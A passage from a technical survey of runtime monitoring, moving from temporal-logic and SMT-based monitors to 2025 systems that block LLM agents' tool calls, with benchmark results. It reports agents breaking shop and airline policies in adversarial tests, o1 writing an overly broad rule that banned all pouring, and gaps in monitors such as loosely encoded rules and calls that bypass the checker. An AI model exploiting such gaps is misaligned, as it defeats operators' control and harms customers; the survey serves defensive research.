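Working with Google, Basin and colleagues used MonPoly to check logs of more than 26 billion events covering two years, splitting the logs into slices and monitoring each slice separately. The space that MonPoly needs can still grow with the length of the trace, polynomially in the worst case, because a rule such as the approval rule requires it to remember every approved name. Time limits in the rules help because they let the monitor discard information that can no longer affect a verdict. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019)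 found that MonPoly's running time on traces of a million steps stayed nearly constant across many rules with different time limits. The paper also constructs a case in which MonPoly does not scale because it stores every relevant occurrence inside a long time window.

### From reporting to enforcing

MonPoly requires every "eventually" to have a deadline, and it waits for the relevant events before giving a verdict. For the report rule, it can detect a violation only after six days without an approval, which is too late to prevent the violation.

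In 2022 François Hublet, David Basin and Srđan Krstić extended MFOTL from monitoring to enforcement. Their enforcer can suppress some events, cause others, and only observe the rest. These three kinds of control resemble those in Khoury and Hallé's classification, but the enforcer must also choose the data in the events it causes.

Suppression is enough for the approval rule and the withdrawal limit. The enforcer drops send(B) at event 3, and the program can try again after event 4. For a rule such as "delete a user's data within 30 days of the user's request", the enforcer has to cause a deletion before the deadline, even if the program attempts nothing. The request identifies whose data to delete. The report rule is harder because an enforcer that created an approval to satisfy the formula would have to pick a manager, and an approval that no manager gave would defeat the rule's purpose.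 Whoever sets up the enforcer therefore has to decide which events it may cause, since the formula does not specify this.

### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for *satisfiability modulo theories*. The input is a formula whose basic statements belong to a theory, such as arithmetic or the theory of strings, and the solver looks for values that make the formula true. Z3 and cvc5 are two widely used solvers. Given the formula x > 5 ∧ (x < 3 ∨ y = x + 1), a typical solver proceeds roughly as follows:

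1. It treats each comparison as a statement that may be true or false, and searches for a combination that makes the whole formula true. It might begin with x > 5 and x < 3.
2. A procedure for arithmetic checks whether these comparisons can hold together. They cannot, so the solver records the conflict and avoids the combination from then on.
3. It tries x > 5 and y = x + 1 instead. The arithmetic procedure finds values, such as x = 6 and y = 7, and the solver returns them as a *model* of the formula.

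If no combination works, the formula is unsatisfiable. Many solvers can then return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the conditions that cannot all be true together. For the three conditions x > 5, x < 3 and y = 2, the first two form a core. A core can help explain why the formula is unsatisfiable, but a formula may have several cores, and the solver need not return the smallest.

Some formulas are too hard for the solver, which then returns "unknown". A monitor that blocks the event in that case remains sound but may stop a program that would have obeyed the policy.

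Monitors use solvers to answer three different questions:

- Does a finished trace obey the policy?
- Does a prefix still have an allowed continuation?
- Which action should replace a wrong one?

### Checking a finished trace

In a finite trace, "always" becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and "once" becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or". Let sᵢ mean that event i is a send, let aᵢ mean that it is an approval, and let rᵢ be the name it contains. For n events, the approval rule unfolds into the following condition for each i from 1 to n:

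sᵢ → (a₁ ∧ r₁ = rᵢ) ∨ … ∨ (aᵢ₋₁ ∧ rᵢ₋₁ = rᵢ)

The quantifier over x has disappeared because rᵢ takes its place. For the trace "approve(A), send(A), send(B), approve(B)", the conditions are:

| Event | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. approve(A) | s₁ → false | true, because the event is not a send |
| 2. send(A) | s₂ → (a₁ ∧ r₁ = r₂) | true, because event 1 approves A |
| 3. send(B) | s₃ → (a₁ ∧ r₁ = r₃) ∨ (a₂ ∧ r₂ = r₃) | false |
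| 4. approve(B) | s₄ → (a₁ ∧ r₁ = r₄) ∨ (a₂ ∧ r₂ = r₄) ∨ (a₃ ∧ r₃ = r₄) | true, because the event is not a send |

At event 3, the first alternative fails because event 1 approves A, not B, and the second fails because event 2 is not an approval, so the solver finds the whole formula unsatisfiable. One possible unsatisfiable core consists of the condition for event 3 and the facts that event 3 is a send to B, that event 1 names A and that event 2 is not an approval. Event 4 is not in the core because an approval after the message cannot satisfy the condition.

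The formula pairs each event with every earlier one, so n events give n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four events give 6 pairs, and 1,000 events give 499,500. If a monitor rebuilt the whole formula after each of 1,000 events, it would write out about 167 million pairs in total. A program that stores the approved names in a set needs only one insertion or lookup per event.

When every fact is known, an SMT solver adds nothing to the verdict. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) note in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* that their own method reduces to substituting values and evaluating the result when a rule refers only to the past and the inputs are exact. A solver may still be convenient because it already supports arithmetic and strings and can explain a violation with an unsatisfiable core.

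Solvers become more useful when some facts are missing. Suppose the log is missing r₃, the recipient of event 3. The trace obeys the rule if r₃ is A and violates it if r₃ is B, so the verdict is open. Now suppose the monitor also has the constraint that nobody receives two messages. Then r₃ cannot be A. Nobody else had approval at that point, so the solver can establish a violation without identifying the recipient.

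In an example from Kallwies and colleagues, a monitor adds up a processor's last three load readings, and the sum must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that stores only ranges computes a sum between 10 and 14 after the third reading. At the fourth, it adds 7 and subtracts the missing reading, again using the range 1 to 5. The result is a range from 12 to 20, so the sum may or may not exceed the limit. If the monitor instead writes v for the missing reading, the sum is (v + 4 + 5) + 7 − v = 16, which exceeds the limit whatever v was.

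Keeping unknown values as variables can make the formula grow with the trace. Kallwies and colleagues prove that the monitor can summarise the past in constant memory without losing any verdicts if the rules use only true-or-false values or only linear equations over real numbers. Rules that mix the two have no such bound in general. In tests on recorded heartbeats, monitors based on ranges could not recover after even a short gap in the data, while the symbolic monitor returned to precise results.

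Measurement errors raise a similar problem. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) considers a warehouse robot whose distance sensor has a fixed calibration error plus a random error in each measurement. The online monitor examines each step separately and never finds enough evidence that the robot has left its permitted area. The solver-based check examines the finished trace and requires the calibration error to be the same throughout. One measurement is compatible with the robot staying inside the area only if this error is positive, and a later measurement contradicts that. No path that fits all the measurements stays inside the area, so the check detects a violation that the online monitor missed.

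Solver-based trace checking goes back at least to 2014, when Marcello Bersani and colleagues applied it to SOLOIST, a temporal language for business services that can also count and average events. They designed their translation for sparse traces, in which events occur at only a few of the recorded moments. (Agent-C in 2025 and VIGIL in 2026 brought SMT solvers to the tool calls of LLM agents.)

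### Whether a prefix can still comply

Suppose a program makes payments of positive amounts, which must total exactly 100 when the run ends. After a payment of 60, the trace does not yet obey the policy, but another payment of 40 would fix that. At a total of 100, the trace obeys the policy, though another payment would break it. At 120, no continuation can comply, because payments cannot reduce the total.

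Checking each prefix as if it were a finished trace gives the same result at 60 and at 120, because neither total is 100. An enforcement monitor has to distinguish the two cases before it lets a payment through, since later payments can bring 60 up to 100 but cannot bring 120 down to it. The monitor could query a solver about one more payment, then two, and so on, but at 120 every answer would be no and the search would never end. A person can see that all future payments together add some m ≥ 0, so it is enough to check whether 120 + m = 100 for some m ≥ 0, which the solver immediately finds unsatisfiable. It is hard to design an algorithm that finds such a summary for arbitrary rules.

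In 2014, Decker, Leucker and Thoma combined temporal logic with SMT solvers in an approach they called *monitoring modulo theories*. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) states that rules in this logic cannot compare a variable's values in different events. In 2022, Luca Geatti, Alessandro Gianola and Nicola Gigante defined *LTLf modulo theories*, which replaces the bare symbols of LTLf with statements from any theory that a solver supports. It allows comparisons between events, such as t′ > t, where t′ is the value of t at the next event.

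Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, worked out when a monitor can look ahead in rules with linear arithmetic. If each event records the running total t, the payment policy says that t always increases and is 100 at the last event. Their method goes through these steps:

1. Build a finite automaton from the rule, treating each comparison as a symbol that is true or false.
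2. From each state of the automaton, explore the possible sequences of later comparisons. For each sequence, write a formula that relates the current values to the later ones.
3. Remove the values in between. For rational numbers, "there is a u with t < u and u < 100" simplifies to "t < 100". This operation is called quantifier elimination.
4. If only finitely many different formulas arise, combine those that lead to an accepting state into a single condition on the current values.
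5. During the run, follow the automaton and test the current values against the condition for its state.

For a total that has not reached 100, the condition is t < 100. When the program attempts a second payment of 60, the monitor tests the new total of 120, finds that compliance would become impossible, and can block the payment. It cannot force the program to pay the missing 40, so a run that stops at 60 still violates the policy.

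The automaton alone would not be enough to tell whether a rule can still be satisfied. Felli and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that x never decreases and equals 2 at some point. On the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, the automaton stays in the same state, although the rule becomes impossible to satisfy at 3. The extra condition x ≤ 2 holds at 0 and 1, when the rule can still be satisfied, and fails from 3 on.

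Step 4 does not always succeed, and no other method can work for every rule. Felli and colleagues prove this with a *counter machine*, a program with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such machines can perform any computation. A rule can use comparisons such as x′ = x + 1 to require that each event follow from the previous one by a legal step of the machine. It can also require that the trace end in a chosen state. Some trace obeys the rule exactly when the machine can reach that state, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine.

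For more restricted rules, the problem is solvable:

| What the rule may compare | Example | Can a monitor always compute the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| values within one event, by linear arithmetic | x + y ≤ 5 | yes |
| values in neighbouring events and constants, by =, ≠, < or ≤ | the running total increases until it is 100 | yes |
| whole numbers, by equality, remainders and comparison with constants | x and y + 1 leave the same remainder when divided by 7 | yes |
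| values in different events, if chains of dependence have a maximum length | at some point x′ > 2y | yes |
| whole numbers, by a minimum gap | x − y ≥ 3 | no |
| values in neighbouring events, by any linear arithmetic | x′ = x + 1 | no |

An algorithm can decide whether some trace satisfies a rule about minimum gaps, but not whether every trace does. A monitor therefore can't always choose correctly among all four verdicts for these rules, because it would have to determine both whether a prefix can still end up satisfying the rule and whether it can still end up violating it.

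How a policy is written may determine whether it falls into a solvable class. If each event recorded only the payment p, the rule would need the equation t′ = t + p′ to compute the total, and that equation is outside all the solvable classes in the table. Recording the total in each event avoids the problem, provided the component that computes the total is correct.

These results matter for enforcement because, in the 2012 theory of controllable and observable events, a monitor can enforce a policy only if an algorithm can decide which prefixes still have an allowed continuation. No algorithm can decide this for all data rules, so a tool must either restrict its rule language or sometimes fail to find an answer.

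Gianola and colleagues extend the method to traces that refer to a database. In their example, a software agent receives concert ticket offers and must always bookmark the cheapest one for a given concert. Its user wants to know whether the agent can still end up with ticket t123. If the current bookmark costs 95, it can if t123 costs 80 but not if t123 costs 100, because the agent would have to replace a cheaper ticket with a more expensive one. The monitor detects this immediately, whereas a monitor that evaluated only the events so far would have to wait until the end of the run.

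The method works backwards from the accepting states and computes what must be true of the data at each earlier state. It assumes that a ticket's price and concert never change once the ticket has appeared, though new tickets may arrive. Gianola and colleagues prove that the computation terminates if, for example, references between tables do not form a cycle and the rules compare numbers only by order and equality. The ticket rule meets these conditions. Gianola and colleagues leave databases whose entries change during the run to future work, so the theorem does not cover a marketplace that revises the price of an existing ticket.

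Their tool MONTHE, which uses cvc5, shows where the cost arises. Gianola and colleagues monitored each rule on five traces and added up the times (presumably in seconds):

| Rule | Size of the formula | Total | Building the automaton | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a short rule about book writing | 9 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| always bookmark the cheapest ticket | 48 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| end up with ticket t123 | 53 | 2.88 | 1.46 | 0.52 |
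| full behaviour of a web shop | 143 | 121.04 | 104.06 | 1.83 |
| full behaviour of a laser technology business | 101 | 158.08 | 144.69 | 1.26 |

For the two largest rules, building the automaton takes most of the time, but a monitor can do that once and reuse the result. The time also depends on a rule's structure as well as its length, since the slowest formula is shorter than the second slowest. The experiments are preliminary and measure monitoring without intervention in a running system.

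### Computing a corrected action

The shields of Bloem and colleagues replace a wrong output with one from a fixed, finite set, such as the colours of traffic lights. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues removed that restriction in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), so a shield can output a number from an infinite range.

In their running example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. The policy has two rules:

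- If x is below 10, the *next* y must be above 9.
- If x is at least 10, the current y must be at most x.

| Step | x | Controller's y | What the rules require | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | y ≤ 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | y ≤ 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | nothing | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | y > 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | y > 9 and y ≤ 10 | 10 |

At step 5, both rules apply and 10 is the only number that satisfies them. The shield replaces 11 with 10 and leaves the other outputs unchanged.

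A solver that considered only the current step could also have found this number, but it would not keep the shield out of states in which the next input can force a violation. Rodríguez and colleagues rule such states out before the run begins:

1. They replace each comparison, such as y > 9, with a true-or-false variable. An additional formula records which combinations of these variables the controller can achieve for each kind of input. For example, if x is 5, no y is both at most 9 and above 9.
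2. The simplified policy contains no numbers, so existing algorithms can solve the game between environment and shield, much as they do for traffic lights.
3. During the run, the shield determines which kind of input x is, and the solution of the game supplies a permitted combination of comparisons.
4. If the controller's output does not fit, Z3 finds a number that does.

The first version of their shield settles on one permitted combination for each situation, so it sometimes corrects an output that breaks no rule. A more flexible version keeps all the winning choices and accepts any output that matches one of them. Designers can also give the solver an objective, such as choosing the permitted number closest to the controller's.

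The method guarantees that the shielded system never violates the policy if two conditions hold. An algorithm must be able to decide the formulas that arise in step 1, which is possible for linear arithmetic. Some controller must also be able to satisfy the policy whatever the environment does. If the first rule in the example required the next y to be above 11, an x of 5 followed by an x of 10 would require a number above 11 and at most 10. No shield exists for that policy, and the designer finds this out before the system runs.

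*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot that follows commands in ordinary language. A language model translates each command into a 17-bit action that encodes the gait, speed, direction and similar settings. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, slope and battery level. One rule limits the speed to 3 on slippery ground. If the model proposes a speed of 5 there, the shield replaces the action with one that complies.

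A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many values, so an algorithm can always decide whether a shield exists, though in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially with the number of bits. Rodríguez and Sánchez report that the shield eliminated the unsafe behaviour in their simulation with negligible run-time overhead.

The guarantee holds whatever the language model proposes, but it covers only the written rules. If the model responds to "turn left" with a safe right turn, the shield allows it. Like the monitors for pumps and centrifuges, the shield depends on correct sensor readings.

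## 2025: the first runtime enforcement systems for LLM agents

Instructions alone do not reliably make an LLM agent follow a policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a simulated online shop whose agent may refund a purchase only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models of 2025, attempted the PayPal refund even though its instructions contained the rule. That year, several research groups responded to such failures by placing monitors outside the model.

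### Why the tool call became the enforcement point

Kamath and colleagues describe an agent's run as a loop:

1. The model reads its prompt and generates text.
2. The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, looks for a tool call in that text.
3. The runtime executes the call, which may change a database or a file.
4. The runtime adds the result to the prompt, and the loop starts again.

If the text contains no tool call, it goes to the user and the run ends. Only step 3 changes anything in the tools, so a monitor between steps 2 and 3 can block a harmful action before it takes effect, whatever led the model to attempt it. A tool call also has a fixed form (a name and a list of arguments), so a rule can refer to the recipient of a payment without interpreting free text.

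This position suits Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor because the runtime can check every call, and the model cannot alter code that runs outside it unless a tool gives it access to that code. The system in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, by Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, checks actions at the same point. It translates a company's policy documents into guard code in advance and runs the guards before each of the agent's actions.

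A monitor of tool calls does not examine the text the user receives, so it can keep a secret out of an answer only by blocking the call that would fetch the secret. Some tools are also so general that a single call can do almost anything. An agent that runs Python programs can read a file and send its contents elsewhere in one call, so the monitor has to analyse the program before it runs, which brings in all the difficulties of static analysis.

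### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, presented one of the earliest of these systems in March. AgentSpec is a small language for rules that consist of a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. Their introductory example concerns an agent that can transfer money. Its user often sends money to a son called Bob, but may also know other people of that name. The complete rule is:

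```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the moment before the agent executes a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds if the recipient is not a family member. In that case the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the transfer. If a rule has several conditions, AgentSpec responds only when all of them hold.

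Rules can use four responses:

- *stop* ends the run, as Schneider's monitors do;
- *user_inspection* leaves the decision to a person;
- *invoke_action* executes an action that the rule's author chose in advance, which resembles insertion by an edit automaton;
- *llm_self_examine* informs the model of the violation and lets it plan a different action.

AgentSpec works with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and intercepts the agent's loop before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. The conditions in its rules are Python functions that receive the user's request and the trace so far, so a programmer can write a condition such as "no authentication has occurred yet". But because the language has no temporal operators, whether such a rule means what its author intended depends on the Python code.

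Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run Python in 422 cases. The rules caught 333 of these programs. In two categories the agent wrote code without the flaw that the instruction requested, so there was nothing to catch. Excluding those two categories, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities. Human inspectors judged 58 of the 333 caught programs harmless and let them run.

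These rules examine the program's text. One looks for a request to a website outside an approved list, combined with a command that outputs the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data flows through the program would make this check more accurate.

In a simulated household, a robot agent without AgentSpec's rules carried out 79% of the hazardous instructions in its worst category. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. In eight driving scenarios, AgentSpec prevented every violation of traffic law. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so these results show how well the rules handle risks known in advance.

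They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. These caught 87% of the risky code in cases that o1 had not seen, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of the rules were crude. For example, when given the vague requirement not to pour liquids in unsafe ways, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water plants.

AgentSpec's checks take a few milliseconds, but they may come too late to help. If a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, a rule that responds at the tenth minute leaves no time to return. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, August 2025) presents a system designed to predict such violations. It describes each situation by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on", and estimates from recorded runs how often one situation follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in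 which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. In household tests with GPT-4o-mini, 40.6% of unmonitored runs became unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. With a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent reduced these figures to 2.6% and 10.4%, while warning it in the prompt reduced them to 14.1% and 47.7%. The predictions guarantee neither soundness nor transparency, since a run may violate the policy despite a high estimate or obey it despite a low one. Each chain was learned from 30 traces, although the paper's own analysis requires at least 530 for its strongest statistical guarantee in this setting.

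### The rules of Agent-C

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, returns to logical guarantees. An event in its traces consists of a tool's name, the arguments of the call, selected facts about the tools' data just before the call, and the output. Five predicates express rules about these events. Agent-C translates each into first-order logic, with variables that range over positions in the trace. In the table, Tₜ is the tool called at position t:

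| Predicate | Example | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Forall | the agent never deletes /root | ∀t: Tₜ = rm → pathₜ ≠ "/root" |
| Exists | the agent creates resource 456 at some point | ∃t: Tₜ = create ∧ idₜ = "456" |
| Before | the agent opens a file before reading it | ∀t: Tₜ = read → ∃s < t: Tₛ = open ∧ fileₛ = fileₜ |
| After | the agent closes every file after opening it | ∀t: Tₜ = open → ∃s > t: Tₛ = close ∧ fileₛ = fileₜ |
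| Seq | the agent uses resource 123 and later disposes of it | ∃t ∃s > t: Tₜ = use ∧ idₜ = "123" ∧ Tₛ = dispose ∧ idₛ = idₜ |

An agent that never reads a file satisfies the Before rule, whereas Seq requires both events to happen. Rules can combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not". The read-then-send policy becomes ¬Seq(read, True, send, True), where each "True" adds no further condition on the event before it.

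Many business rules depend on facts that do not appear in earlier calls, such as who placed an order. The developers of the tools supply functions that look up such facts without changing them. One rule for the online shop says that before the agent retrieves an order's details, it must have identified the customer by e-mail address, and that customer must own the order. With o for the order number, the translation is roughly:

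∀t: Tₜ = get_order_details(o) → ∃s < t: Tₛ = find_user_id_by_email ∧ outputₛ = owner(o)

The full rule also requires that the customer lookup succeeded and that the order exists. An alternative for customers who give their name and postcode works the same way.

### Whether a call leaves an allowed continuation

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the extended trace into a formula that fixes the events so far and leaves later ones open. The solver Z3 then checks whether this formula and the policy can both be true. If they can, some continuation satisfies the policy, and Agent-C allows the call. This is the previous section's test of whether a prefix can still comply.

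Kamath and colleagues considered requiring that *every* continuation obey the policy. But a monitor that applied this test would block nearly everything, because even after a customer has authenticated, the agent could still retrieve somebody else's order.

The continuation must be finite, so Agent-C requires that a special end event occur at some position and that only end events follow it.

Searching for a continuation matters when several rules interact. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens and may not close files after logging out. It has opened a file and now proposes to log out. The logout breaks neither rule by itself, but the agent could then never close the file without breaking the second rule. The solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, so Agent-C blocks the logout.

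The search adds nothing for the authentication rule, because an agent that has not yet broken the rule could always comply by ending the run. The shop rules that Kamath and colleagues print are all Before rules like this one, so a lookup of past events would give the same verdicts as the search.

### Backtracking and re-prompting

In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives her order number. With DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent follows a policy written in English, the agent retrieved the order at once and disclosed its details without authenticating her. With Agent-C, one possible course of such a conversation is:

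| Proposed call | Solver's result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| retrieve Sofia's order | unsatisfiable, because no authentication has occurred | Agent-C discards the call |
| find the user by e-mail address | satisfiable | the tool returns Sofia's user ID |
| retrieve Sofia's order | satisfiable, because the owner matches this ID | the tool returns the order |
| retrieve another customer's order | unsatisfiable, because the owner differs | Agent-C discards the call |

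How Agent-C obtains a different call after a rejection depends on its access to the model. A language model generates text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C can read these probabilities and control the generation:

1. The model generates the name of a tool, here the one that retrieves an order. A grammar restricts the output to well-formed tool calls.
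2. The model generates the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model generates it again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the order's owner and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds no allowed continuation, Agent-C backtracks, which means that it deletes the tokens back to the tool's name. The model then generates another call, with a penalty on repeating the rejected one.
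5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message as a harmless tool call. The message is then part of the model's next prompt.

Providers of closed models do not reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so for these models Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it, and sends the whole prompt again if the check fails. Kamath and colleagues compared this re-prompting with backtracking on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Both methods prevented every violation, but the agent completed 42.1% of the shop tasks with backtracking and 36.5% with re-prompting. Re-prompting also discarded about 257 tokens per call to the model, compared with 18 for backtracking.

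### Obligations still open at the end

Suppose again that the agent must close every file it opens. It has opened one, and the model generates a final answer instead of another tool call. Agent-C adds the end event to the trace and runs the solver again. Only end events may follow an end event, so no close can occur, and the formula is unsatisfiable. Agent-C then withholds the model's answer and ends the run with a different event that marks an error, without closing the file.

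An edit automaton could have inserted the call to close the file. Agent-C instead lets each permitted call through at once, because the model cannot continue without the result. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if the program may attempt any sequence of events, monitors that work this way can enforce only safety properties. The rule that an opened file must be closed is not a safety property. Agent-C can block calls that would make closing the file impossible and report that the file is still open, but it cannot make the agent close it.

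### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

Kamath and colleagues call a trace compliant if some continuation of it satisfies the policy. They prove two theorems:

- If a trace is compliant and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with this call added is also compliant.
- If a run ends with the normal end event, its trace is compliant at every step.

The first theorem follows from the algorithm, because Agent-C returns a call the model proposes only after the solver has found an allowed continuation. The only other call it can return is the harmless error message, which no rule mentions. The second theorem excludes runs that end in an error, such as the one with the open file.

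The proof of the second theorem relies on an assumption that is false for some policies: that a tool's output cannot make a compliant trace non-compliant, because rules refer only to the outputs of earlier calls. For example, a policy might require the agent to issue a receipt, allow a receipt only after a successful payment, and allow only one payment attempt. Before the payment, the solver can find a continuation in which the payment succeeds. If the bank declines the payment, no allowed continuation remains. In the terms of Basin and colleagues, the monitor can observe the bank's reply but not control it. The theorem still holds, because the check at the end of the run detects the problem and Agent-C ends the run with an error.

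Agent-C also appears to be transparent as long as the solver always returns an answer. Every prefix of an allowed trace has at least one allowed continuation, the rest of that trace, so Agent-C should not reject any call in the trace.

The guarantee of soundness depends on several assumptions:

- *The rules express the policy.* The shop allows refunds to an *existing* gift card. The condition that Kamath and colleagues give as its translation accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card", whether or not the customer has such a card. Unless another rule or the tool itself rejects it, an invented card would pass.
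- *The facts about the tools are true and stay true.* Agent-C relies on the functions that look up an order's owner or status, and it assumes that no other process changes the data. If a warehouse ships an order between the check and the cancellation, the agent may cancel an order that it should have left alone.
- *The solver answers.* Kamath and colleagues limit each query to two minutes. Agent-C rejects the call if the solver runs out of time, which preserves soundness but not transparency.
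- *Every call passes through Agent-C.* If the agent can reach the database by another route, the theorem does not cover what it does there.

### Results on tau-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on tau-bench, a 2024 set of simulated customer service conversations with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, plays the customer. The researchers added 17 adversarial tasks for each business, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. For example, one customer tries to cancel another passenger's reservation, and a shopper wants to change an order without giving a name, e-mail address or postcode.

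The evaluation used three metrics. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy throughout. *Utility* is the share in which it also completed the customer's task. *Harm* is the share of adversarial tasks in which it broke the policy and carried out the forbidden request.

For two leading closed models of 2025, the results without and with Agent-C were as follows, in percent:

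| Model and tasks | Conformance | Utility | Harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 29.4 → 0 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 3.9 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 2.0 → 0 |

The conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 77.4% average includes adversarial tasks. On ordinary tasks alone, the unmonitored model followed the policy in about 86% of cases. The harm figures are based on few tasks, with the 29.4% rate representing 5 of 17. Harm is defined to count only runs that broke the policy, so it must be zero when conformance is 100%.

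Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard only on open-weight models, three sizes of Qwen3, which also date from 2025. Each cell gives conformance and utility on the ordinary tasks, in percent:

| Tasks and monitor | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Agent-C | 100 / 53.3 | 100 / 52.8 | 100 / 42.1 |
| Shop, AgentSpec | 84.1 / 37.4 | 85.2 / 32.0 | 85.8 / 29.4 |
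| Shop, DynaGuard | 77.1 / 9.6 | 79.8 / 8.4 | 69.2 / 7.2 |
| Shop, no monitor | 37.7 / 25.5 | 31.4 / 17.5 | 23.5 / 11.3 |
| Airline, Agent-C | 100 / 35.8 | 100 / 35.2 | 100 / 39.3 |
| Airline, AgentSpec | 79.3 / 38.7 | 73.3 / 34.0 | 65.3 / 26.7 |
| Airline, DynaGuard | 69.4 / 17.0 | 74.7 / 24.0 | 65.8 / 16.8 |
| Airline, no monitor | 35.3 / 17.3 | 30.7 / 14.7 | 34.7 / 12.0 |

Agent-C has the highest utility in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, where AgentSpec leads with 38.7%. DynaGuard's low utility in the shop may be due to how many calls it rejects. In one conversation that Kamath and colleagues describe, it allowed a forbidden retrieval but then rejected many other calls.

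The comparison with AgentSpec partly reflects how Kamath and colleagues wrote its rules. In one adversarial task, the agent with AgentSpec authenticated a customer and then tried to retrieve an order that belonged to somebody else. AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions, so a rule's author could probably have added a check of the owner. (Later studies have also used AgentSpec as a baseline.)

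Agent-C made the agent slower. With Qwen3-32B, an average ordinary task took 480 seconds, against 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a monitor.

### How utility can rise

Agent-C can block forbidden calls without lowering utility, because utility already counts a task as failed if the agent broke the policy, even if the customer got what they wanted. After a blocked call, the agent can still find a permitted way to finish. In one conversation, a customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles, and Qwen3-8B first tried to retrieve the order without authentication. After Agent-C rejected the call, the model identified the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange.

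For the stronger models, this happened less often than one might expect from the conformance figures. On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised the conformance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 30 percentage points but its utility by only 1.5, so most of the runs that would have broken the policy instead obeyed it without completing the task. A monitor cannot correct an agent that books the wrong flight if the policy permits the booking.

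### What 100% conformance covers

The 100% figure refers to the rules as Kamath and colleagues encoded them. For instance, the shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before it cancels an order. The trace contains tool calls but not the conversation, so the test setup adds a tool, *action_confirmed*, that records the customer's consent, and the rule requires a call to this tool before the cancellation. If the agent calls it without asking the customer, the trace satisfies the rule even though the agent has broken the policy.

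Encoding errors can also go unnoticed in tests. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into rules. Qwen3-8B achieved 100% conformance and 42.1% utility on the ordinary tasks with both these rules and the handwritten ones. But Claude's rule for looking up a customer's details accepts any user ID after a successful authentication, whereas the handwritten rule requires the ID that the authentication returned. Under Claude's rule, an authenticated customer could therefore obtain somebody else's details. Ordinary customers seldom ask for other people's details, and Kamath and colleagues report no test of Claude's rules on the adversarial tasks.

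## 2026: checking an agent's whole trace with solvers and automata

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on two businesses, each with a fixed set of tools and one policy document. Many agents now use *skills* instead, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks publish for other people's agents. The instructions often include rules, such as asking before deleting anything, but usually nothing enforces them.

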